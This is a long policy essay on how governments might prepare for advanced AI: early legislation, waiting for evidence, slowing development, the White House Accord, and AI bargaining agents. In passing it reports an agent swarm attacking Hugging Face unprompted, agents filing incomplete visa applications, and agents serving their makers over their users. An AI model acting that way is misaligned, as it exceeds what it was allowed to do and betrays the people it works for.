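In January, Leicht (2026) forecast in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that Congress would be ready to act on AI soon after the November midterm elections, and that the chance would pass around late 2027, once candidates began campaigning for the presidential primaries. The first half of that forecast looks reasonable so far. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor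 in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, and members of Congress are discussing proposals ranging from compulsory off switches to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

It is much less certain that any of this will become law. Democrats won both chambers, but National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) points out that President Trump can veto their bills and that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Some drafts are ready, including *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan on the most advanced models, and one that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers.

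In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht also gives reasons not to count on a crisis to prompt action. He notes that job losses may come as slightly fewer vacancies each year, with no month bad enough to make headlines. Investigators may discover that AI helped with a cyberattack only after public attention has moved on. If the first scandal involves a faked video, legislators may pass a law about faked videos and consider the matter closed. He compares such a law to the Maginot Line, the forts that France built against an infantry assault and that the German army drove around in 1940. He thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians take positions then and rarely revisit them.

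Leicht's advice applies only to some kinds of law. He thinks writing detailed rules for superintelligence now is mostly wasted effort, because nobody knows enough about the systems or their dangers. Unemployment support that can expand quickly is a better subject for a draft law, since officials already understand how such payments work. He would also keep some technical questions out of public debate for a time so that the parties can compromise. He admits that this delays the public's say, and people who distrust the AI companies have good reason to dislike it.

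### Company interests, badly aimed rules and present harms

Critics can fairly ask who profits from calls to prepare urgently. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic called for compulsory safety tests while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may take a warning that a product is dangerously powerful as evidence that it is valuable. A large company may also welcome rules it already follows. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones resembling industry practice became law.

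The reply is that much of the industry is paying to prevent regulation. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) report in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leading the Future, a political fund generally opposed to AI rules, had raised over $100 million from donors including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Anthropic's framework would also let the government stop Anthropic's own releases, and would exempt small competitors. Anthropic still has its own interests at stake. Leicht argues in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that a leading AI company can no longer be a neutral authority, a policy advocate and a political renegade at once. But if legislators suddenly want a bill and only companies have one ready, they will probably use the companies' bill, so people who distrust the industry have a reason to start drafting their own now.

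The danger of badly aimed rules is better documented, partly by Amodei himself. He says that when Anthropic wrote fixed safety requirements for its future models, some that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. Amending a statute is much harder than rewriting a company policy. The limit of 10²⁵ operations could also miss dangerous models, since Anthropic expects that developers may eventually need less computing power to train one.

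*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) replies that governments can avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well, and stresses that this takes a long time. That answers the objection for experts and testing laboratories, which are useful whatever form the danger takes. The objection still applies to binding rules, which need someone with the authority to revise them.

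*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns, however, that a president with broad power to shut down models could use it against companies he dislikes. The institute wants a clear threshold and a hearing before a judge. It cites Anthropic's draft, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. A fixed number is harder to abuse but also harder to adjust when a new danger appears. As a compromise for emergencies, Anthropic's framework would let the agency impose a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it.

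Other critics say that planning for human-level AI draws attention away from people AI is already harming. In Tech Policy Press' *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*, Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI predicted that child-safety lawsuits and the enforcement of existing laws would affect the industry far more than proposed legislation. If he is right, hiring a few more lawyers for a state attorney general might achieve more this year than another bill in Congress.

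Leicht proposes laws that address both present harms and future risks. Chatbots that flatter or deceive children already do harm, and the same tendencies would be more dangerous in a more capable system, so he would rather test models for them than only check users' ages. Future risks do not seem to have pushed children off the agenda in Congress, since the National Law Review lists online safety for children among the measures most likely to pass. Leicht's approach works less well where present and future problems need different remedies. Testing models for biological weapons risks does not help a man whose benefits stopped because of a faulty program, and an agency with ten specialists may have to choose which problem they work on.

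## The case for waiting for evidence and building resilience

People who want to wait for evidence usually want governments to put off rules that make sense only if human-level AI is close, and meanwhile to make institutions better at coping with harm from any source. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws.

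### Why a better model may change little for years

Narayanan and Kapoor separate methods, applications and adoption. Methods are the models and the techniques for training them, applications are the products built on the models, and adoption happens when people change how they work to use those products. A company can improve its methods overnight with a new release, but applications and adoption depend on hospitals, courts and firms.

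AI applications develop slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors who had spotted the illness themselves. Training a system safely can also take a long time. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because much of their practice had to happen on real roads.

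Adoption is slower still. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one until they realised that they could put electric power wherever they wanted it, and rebuilt their factories around the production line. Productivity took decades to rise because they had to do this rebuilding and change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think most organisations have yet to make the equivalent change for AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

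Narayanan gives a newer example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the engineer would finish only one and a half times as fast.

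### Why they distrust plans for a single future

Some protections against one kind of AI make another kind more dangerous. If AI might escape human control, a government may want only a few licensed companies to have the best models. But if AI is a normal technology, the main danger is that people will use it to gain power over others, and the licences would make that easier. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that compromise between the two views will often fail.

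They also reject calculations based on the probability of disaster. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but nobody has a comparable basis for AI. They would therefore refuse to estimate p, the chance of mass job loss in the earlier payment system example. But a government without an estimate of p must still decide whether to build the system, and not building it makes sense only if p is low, there will be plenty of warning, or early designs are poor.

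They want robust policies rather than estimates of the odds, much as the RAND researchers do. Their main recommendation is resilience, the ability to take a shock and keep working. Like RAND, they want technical experts in government, and they would add early warning systems, compulsory reports of AI accidents and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour measures that would help if AI is normal but make a superintelligence harder to control, such as letting developers publish models for anyone to run. They advise caution with these measures and readiness to change course, though changing course may be impossible once a model is published, because nobody can recall the copies.

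Governments can wait to act on superintelligence without delaying all other AI regulation. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument for waiting doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as faked videos. The paper it reviews also says that governments should regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear.

### What they defended and revised in 2026

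The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreed that AI would change jobs slowly, but thought the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies release.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who don't need to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new tool helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders used them to fix the flaws. They admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

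People who favor waiting for evidence think restrictions would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. To gain more time, a government would have to control what companies release and perhaps what researchers publish. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software, which later made online banking possible, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some.

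Narayanan's July talk is more cautious about the future than the 2025 essay. He says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor had acknowledged that self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, but thought the field was nowhere close to it. He now says people should take the companies' plans for it seriously. The abstract of a May seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026), also treats the automation of most cognitive labour as a serious possibility.

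Narayanan still expects the change to take decades, partly because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are unreliable. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might complete the same 70% of tasks on every attempt, in which case an employer could safely assign it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

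Another of the team's projects gives agents research questions that human researchers have answered but not yet published. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the agents did all the engineering in two such cases, but the original researchers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in August that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are weak evidence, and agents may soon be able to do it.

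### Doubts about the forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if models improved rapidly. James Fodor doubts that such progress will come so soon. In "Why I Am Still Skeptical About AGI by 2030", he argues that forecasts of AGI within three to five years, including those in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", depend too much on extending scaling laws, the measured patterns in how models improve as developers add data and computing power. He still expects steady progress and wider use. Trends can stop, but the accuracy scores from Narayanan's team were still rising this year, so a government that relies on Fodor's view needs a reason to expect a slowdown before 2030.

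Other critics ask who benefits from the forecasts. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes AGI as "deep hype", a promise of total transformation at an unspecified date. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but the date for AGI can always be moved, so nobody can show that the promise has failed and investors keep paying. He argues that venture capitalists also gain because, when a technology is expected to remake civilisation, today's laws look obsolete and private companies look like its natural guardians.

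This is a good reason to distrust a company that gives no date or test. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasters who name a year and a measurable event, or Anthropic's call for compulsory tests that could block its own releases. A motive also doesn't show that a forecast is wrong, and critics can find motives on both sides. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

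### Dean Ball's test for new laws

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also wants to wait before passing most laws about advanced AI, but he expects far more from the technology. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, written in late 2025, he guesses that developers will first build transformative AI between 2029 and 2035. He thinks it must be able to pursue a goal sensibly over a long period and learn from experience in a lasting way, and today's models can do neither. Once AI can do both, he expects companies run almost entirely by AI to outcompete other companies wherever the law allows them. Narayanan thinks that people using AI can stay ahead of AI acting alone, and that governments should prevent AI from owning and running companies.

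The gap between them widened in 2026, when Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the leading laboratories had begun automating large parts of their research. He expects each laboratory's effective workforce to grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

Ball will act on such predictions in his own life, but he wants much more confidence before recommending a law that imposes real burdens on millions of people. Laws are hard to undo, and they lock in the assumptions of whoever wrote them. SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, would have covered models based on how much computing power was used to train them. Ball says those thresholds were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. He opposed the bill because models then couldn't reflect on a problem,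 catch their own mistakes and start again, and he publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing o1, a model trained to reason before answering, he decided that it had changed. A year later he supported a successor bill, SB 53.

That is a better way to wait than most, because Ball said beforehand what would change his mind. But about a year passed between o1 and a bill he could support, which is a long time if the danger grows within months. A reader who commented on his essay raised a related problem. Ball predicts that AI politics will become cruder and more populist, so a legislature that waits may be less able to act even if it knows more about what to do. His partial answer is to lay foundations now that would be useful with or without transformative AI, which in practice is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

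### What a court, a ministry and a school would do

Narayanan and Kapoor want help to go to organizations that can't defend themselves, including schools, hospitals and small public agencies. That would include paying experts to attack an organization's computers and report the weaknesses, as technology companies already do. Their other principles, and Ball's, suggest roughly this division of work for three institutions.

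| Institution | Do now | Leave until the evidence is clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Hire experts to test the filing system; try AI tools on closed cases before live ones; make sure a clerk can reverse any automated step | Rules that assume machines will replace judges or lawyers |
| Ministry | Recruit technical staff; require reports of serious AI accidents; protect whistleblowers; pay for security in small agencies; decide who warns whom in an attack | Licences to build AI models; permanent benefits designed for mass unemployment |
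| School | Get outside help to secure pupils' records; practise working without the network; teach pupils what AI gets wrong; try tutoring software in a few classes first | A curriculum designed around predicted jobs in 2040 |

Most of the items in the middle column would be worth having even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. The ministry's list in the last column is the most disputed. People who expect mass job loss within ten years would say that work on a benefit system should start earlier, for the reasons in the worked example.

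### Resilience also takes years

Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions achieve little because dangerous abilities spread within months. But a school district that needs three years to replace its computer systems won't be ready within months. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise are obvious. If institutions are that slow to adopt useful tools, they will probably be slow to adopt defensive ones.

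They accept much of this. They call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, and in May they could find no concrete federal action even on transparency, which both camps support. They reply that restrictions make unprepared institutions more fragile, because a single cheaper way of training models could defeat the restrictions all at once. That is a strong argument for preparing early but a weak one against a short delay, and they themselves say that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. A hospital could do a lot with three extra months, but only if it has somebody to fix its software.

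Slow adoption also protects an institution only from changes it can refuse. A hospital can wait ten years before letting software make diagnoses, but it can't stop criminals from using AI to attack its network in the meantime. Narayanan says AI has already made lawsuits easier to file, which he counts as good news for lawyers' jobs, but it also means more cases for courts that have no additional judges. It would be sensible for institutions to prepare first for threats that don't depend on their own adoption of AI.

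### A technology that could help install itself

AI might do much of the work of fitting itself into a workplace, which electric motors couldn't do for the factories that used them. It could write the code that connects it to an insurer's old databases, draft new procedures and train the staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If adoption used to be slow because skilled people had to work out how to use each new machine, AI that can do skilled work would remove part of the delay.

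Narayanan replies that the main obstacles are outside the laboratory. An insurer can't find out what its customers need, or who will answer for a wrong decision, by writing more code. Experienced staff know things nobody has written down, and some laws forbid automated decisions. A new treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients, however quickly AI designs it. He concludes that even self-improving AI would not suddenly put everyone out of work.

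The reply is convincing for medicine, but one of the obstacles he lists is reliability, which depends partly on the models. He hopes it will improve, so a laboratory might remove that obstacle after all. The reply is also weaker where new companies can compete. An established insurer has to change its databases, contracts and habits, while a new bookkeeping firm could design everything around AI from the start and win clients who can switch within a month. Translation is a useful case because customers can often switch just as easily, but the evidence is unsettled. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in 2026 Narayanan described their employment as more or less stable.

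## The case for slowing AI development until institutions are ready

If a legislature needs four years to prepare for a change that AI will bring in two, people can try to speed up the legislature or slow down AI. Supporters of a slowdown doubt that legislatures will ever move fast enough. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. This year's proposals range from a two-week wait to a delay of about ten years.

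### A request for brakes

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. According to the letter, which Fortune (2026) quotes, the world has neither the technical tools nor the institutions to do this today. The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

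Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies don't slow down on their own. A laboratory that spends six months checking a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each keeps up the pace even if all would prefer to slow down. They could agree on a limit, but each would need a way to check that the others kept to it.

The letter would shorten the delay between deciding to slow AI development and doing so, but it would not by itself give a court or a ministry extra time. If governments needed three years to work out how to inspect one another's computing centres, a 2029 decision to slow down would take effect in 2032. Doing that work now would give governments the option of slowing down sooner without committing them to it. The signatories are vague about what institutions would do with the time. thezvi's *Frontier Lab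 Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post, quotes them as wanting to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

The US government already has a crude way to slow AI deployment. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But the signatories worry most about companies using each model to build the next one, and holding back a release doesn't by itself prevent that.

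### An extra year or two

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk they pose. When campaigners asked for a pause in 2023, he saw no use for one, because models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that this has changed. AI has begun to speed up AI research, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

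Laboratories would do most of the work during a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better day-to-day operations, training models to act on human values, finding out what happens inside them, and more testing. For everyone else, Amodei mentions time to discuss publicly how society should use AI.

He proposes slowing AI development in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on pace. Governments would have to help, since some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

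In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. The period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. Anthropic will meanwhile try its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

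In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day wait would add about four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress. The six-week training delay would add only two or three days because the company's researchers would keep working during it, though he thinks his model slightly understates this. All these figures are medians from very wide ranges.

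Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run. Its writer still believes the company moved something, because the delay also appears in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. A voluntary wait is also easy to abandon, and Anthropic has already dropped one promise to pause.

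### Superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay. Its forecasters think companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and they expect the race to end in human extinction or in a tiny group holding permanent power. *AI 2040*, which the group published in July, sets out a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have taken over AI research completely, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040.

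Under the deal, companies make all their AI research public. Governments can then see what the companies are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies in several countries also catch up with the leaders, so no single group gets far ahead. The forecasters recommend Plan A but don't expect it to happen.

They want so many years because they doubt that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. Lifland adds that America's lead over China is much shorter than the delay he thinks necessary, so the United States can't delay that long alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing.

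### Which preparations would fit

The table compares the time each proposal might gain with the time different preparations take. The four-year payment system and the twenty-year pension reform are the illustrative cases from earlier sections.

| Proposal | Time gained | Could fit | Would not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None until governments use the tools | Developing the tools | Any reform that needs AI to slow down first |
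| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About four weeks | Some extra tests of a new model | Passing a law |
| A 60-to-90-day wait, set by law | Three and a half to five months | A government study | Training a corps of independent testers |
| Amodei's goal | One to two years | A testing law, if Congress moved quickly, and its first inspectors | The payment system |
| Plan A | About eleven years from the deal to superintelligence | The payment system; six years' experience for new lawyers | The pension reform |

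Even Plan A's eleven years may mislead a treasury, because the plan delays superintelligence, and AI well short of that could do most office work. Payroll tax revenue might fall long before 2040. Courts would gain least from any of these proposals, because a program that can draft a passable legal claim is already on sale. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more in November.

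Whether a pause lengthens warning time depends on when it happens. In the payment system example, a government that waits for clear evidence of mass job loss gets one year's warning. If companies pause for two years before that evidence appears, the evidence and the losses both arrive two years later, and the government still has only one year's warning. Such a pause helps only a government that is already building the system. A two-year pause between the evidence and the losses would give the waiting government three years' warning and cut the cost of having waited from 32 to 12.

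### Presidents, rivals and patients

President Trump rejects a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes his reply to Amodei, "whoever wins AI wins". Trump has also vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. If he's right that the first country to build advanced AI will dominate the others, a year's delay could do more harm than any reform it made possible would do good.

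Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, objects on narrower grounds. In September he implied that AI companies don't need to slow down together, and ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. On this view, each company can hold back a product that isn't ready without any agreement on pace. That works for dangers a company can find in its own model, but it does little for a ministry that needs the whole industry to slow down so that it has time to prepare.

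Supporters of a slowdown also worry about rivalry between states. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China while seeking its cooperation on safety. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, described his plan as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The chip controls make that charge easier to believe. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't commit either country to a limit on the pace of development.

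Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI speeds up medicine as much as its developers hope. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he still accepts some delay. Governments might recover part of the lost time by shortening drug approval.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A limit on the pace of AI development could protect the current leaders if it kept others from catching up, though Plan A would deliberately let them catch up.

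Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares him to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to become extremely dangerous. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to twelve weeks.

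### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

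Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common auditors or methods, so the companies choose their own. The Accord leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will later turn these steps into law, none of which limits how fast a company develops AI.

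Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees a turn towards lighter regulation since the president's June order on pre-release checks.

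The administration has since done more than the signing suggested it would. In October Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force set up committees on incidents, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and a group to ensure that companies carry out the Accord. Clayton is considering compulsory incident reports. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) says he cited Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The FTC is also investigating several AI companies.

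On 3 December, officials and the six companies set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the end of January. As of early December, it is too soon to know whether the companies will meet these dates or what the auditors will find.

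Amodei's proposal to use outside evaluators has been tried for longer. Anthropic says it has begun working with them, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the laboratories haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Would institutions use the time?

The case for slowing AI development until institutions are ready depends on institutions using the extra time, and their record is poor. Campaigners first asked for a pause in 2023. No pause followed, but Congress has had three more years and still hasn't passed a law requiring companies to test their most powerful models. Part of that delay was reasonable, since even Amodei thought it was too early for detailed rules. The evidence became much stronger this summer, and the main federal responses so far have been a page of voluntary commitments and a task force with 120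 days to report, which is longer than the 60 to 90 days that a waiting period might gain.

A slowdown could even reduce the pressure on governments to act. If Leicht is right that laws follow public alarm, two years without a startling new model would give a finance minister a good excuse to postpone an unpopular tax reform.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project argue that most AI policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. This is a useful test of the claim that "society will have time to prepare", which leaves out such details. For a pension reform, the writer would have to explain which government starts work during the slowdown, how it gets the votes, and why the next government doesn't repeal the reform.

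The payment system gives a rough idea of how much extra warning matters. Each extra year saves 10 units if mass job loss occurs and the government uses the year to build the system. If p is the chance of mass job loss and q is the chance that the government uses the year, the average saving is 10 × p × q. With p at 30% and q at 50%, that is 1.5 units. Delaying new medicines by a year could easily do more harm than that, although the same delay might also help many other institutions and make the AI itself safer.

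The same government could do the cheap first part of the work now, without asking anyone to slow down. Safety researchers can't do their work in advance in the same way, because they need to study capable models, which have only just appeared. The researchers could probably make better use of an extra year than a finance ministry that hasn't started work.

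## The cases for rebuilding institutions around AI and for keeping them human

Governments have to decide what courts, councils and professions should become, whether they prepare early, wait for evidence or gain time through a slowdown. Some writers want institutions to use AI for work they could never afford to have people do. Others believe institutions depend on people taking part in them and answering for the results, so handing the thinking to AI would ruin them even if it rarely made mistakes.

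### Bargaining over a building site

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier makes an ambitious case for rebuilding institutions around AI. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours could agree on a price for the smoke without a regulator. In practice they would have to find one another, settle terms and enforce them, and these transaction costs are the usual reason for setting one rule for everybody. Krier thinks AI might do for pennies work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today. Each person would have an agent that learned their preferences and negotiated for them.

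Suppose a city bans building work after 6 p.m., and a developer would gain $30,000 by working until ten for a month. Nine of the ten nearby households would put up with the noise for $1,000 each. The tenth has a newborn baby and would want $8,000. The late work would do $17,000 of harm and bring a gain of $30,000, so the ban costs the developer and the households $13,000 between them. No council official knows which household has the baby, and a lawyer might charge more than $13,000 to find out and draft ten contracts. AI agents could do it in minutes. They might also find something cheaper, such as a month in a hotel for the family. If the late work were worth only $12,000, the developer would not offer enough and the street would stay quiet.

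Any household could try to hold out for the whole $13,000. To prevent this, Krier proposes that the neighbours pool their agents. Each household privately states the least it would accept, and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that households would not benefit from exaggerating, because it might prevent the deal and because everyone receives the same price if the deal goes through.

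In this example, though, the lowest equal payment that all ten households would accept is $8,000 each, or $80,000 in total, so the deal fails even though everyone could have gained. Paying each household its own minimum would cost only $17,000, but then each would have a reason to overstate that minimum. As a further safeguard, Krier proposes a fee, charged as a percentage of the price a household claims. The fee would discourage bluffing, but the family with the baby, whose need is real, could have to pay eight times as much as its neighbours.

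The deal also depends on who holds which right at the start. If residents have a right to quiet, the developer pays them. If the developer has a right to make noise, residents would have to pay at least $30,000 to stop work that does them $17,000 of harm, so the work goes ahead and they get nothing. When the late work is worth only $12,000, the starting right can also determine whether it happens. A right to quiet keeps the street silent, but under a right to noise the neighbours must raise $12,000 to stop the work, and a family that would refuse $7,000 to give up its quiet may have only $500 to spend on keeping it. Krier calls the starting right a constitutional choice and leaves it to existing law and elected governments.

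He otherwise keeps a large role for the state. Courts would enforce the contracts, and the law would forbid dangers that nobody can price, such as releasing a deadly pathogen. The state would pay for a good agent for people who could not afford one, much as it provides public defenders for poor defendants. Everyone's agent would have an equal vote on questions such as a neighbourhood's character, regardless of the owner's wealth.

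### Whether the agents would know and serve their owners

Part of the difficulty is knowing what people want. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a theoretical result by the economist Annie Liang about matching people with one another. When personality is complicated enough, meeting two people in person beats searching through an unlimited number of AI stand-ins, because the stand-ins' errors outweigh the benefit of having more of them. The result applies only loosely to noise complaints, which are simpler than friendship. But Krier himself says, in Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, that today's systems cannot learn on the job as a new employee does, an ability his bargaining agents would need.

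Agents may also serve someone other than their users. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on digital markets, predicts that companies will design agents and make money from them. If one company supplies both the developer's agent and the neighbours', the neighbours have reason to wonder whose interests come first. Krier expects customers to abandon disloyal agents quickly, but they would first have to notice the disloyalty. A resident who receives $1,000 will not easily find out that a better agent would have got her $2,000.

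Bargaining also becomes harder when people disagree about the harm, as Andrei and Garlappi point out in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (2025). The developer may think the dust is harmless while the family thinks it will damage the baby's lungs. The paper proposes payments that depend partly on results everyone can observe later, which would let people with different beliefs make a deal.

ARIA, a British government research agency, has a similar vision of AI agents that negotiate for people and verify that others keep their word (Obadia, 2026). Nobody has yet shown that the residents of a street would accept such a system.

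### What becomes scarce when judgement is cheap

Making bargaining easier would not make its results trustworthy. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), Lauri Lovén, a computing researcher at the University of Oulu in Finland, argues that institutions will run short of trust and the means of checking. Economists commonly hold that AI makes prediction easy and leaves human judgement valuable. For example, a program estimates whether a borrower will repay, and a banker decides whether to lend. Lovén thinks this division no longer holds. Models now rank job applicants, suggest diagnoses and write peer reviews, and their output looks like competent judgement and costs almost nothing to produce.

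Earlier technologies made food, mechanical power and information abundant, and institutions found new ways to organise them. Judgement is different because courts, universities and licensing bodies produce it themselves, so AI competes with them directly. Lovén expects four other things to become scarce.

| What becomes scarce | Meaning | Example: a permit for late building work |
|---|---|---|
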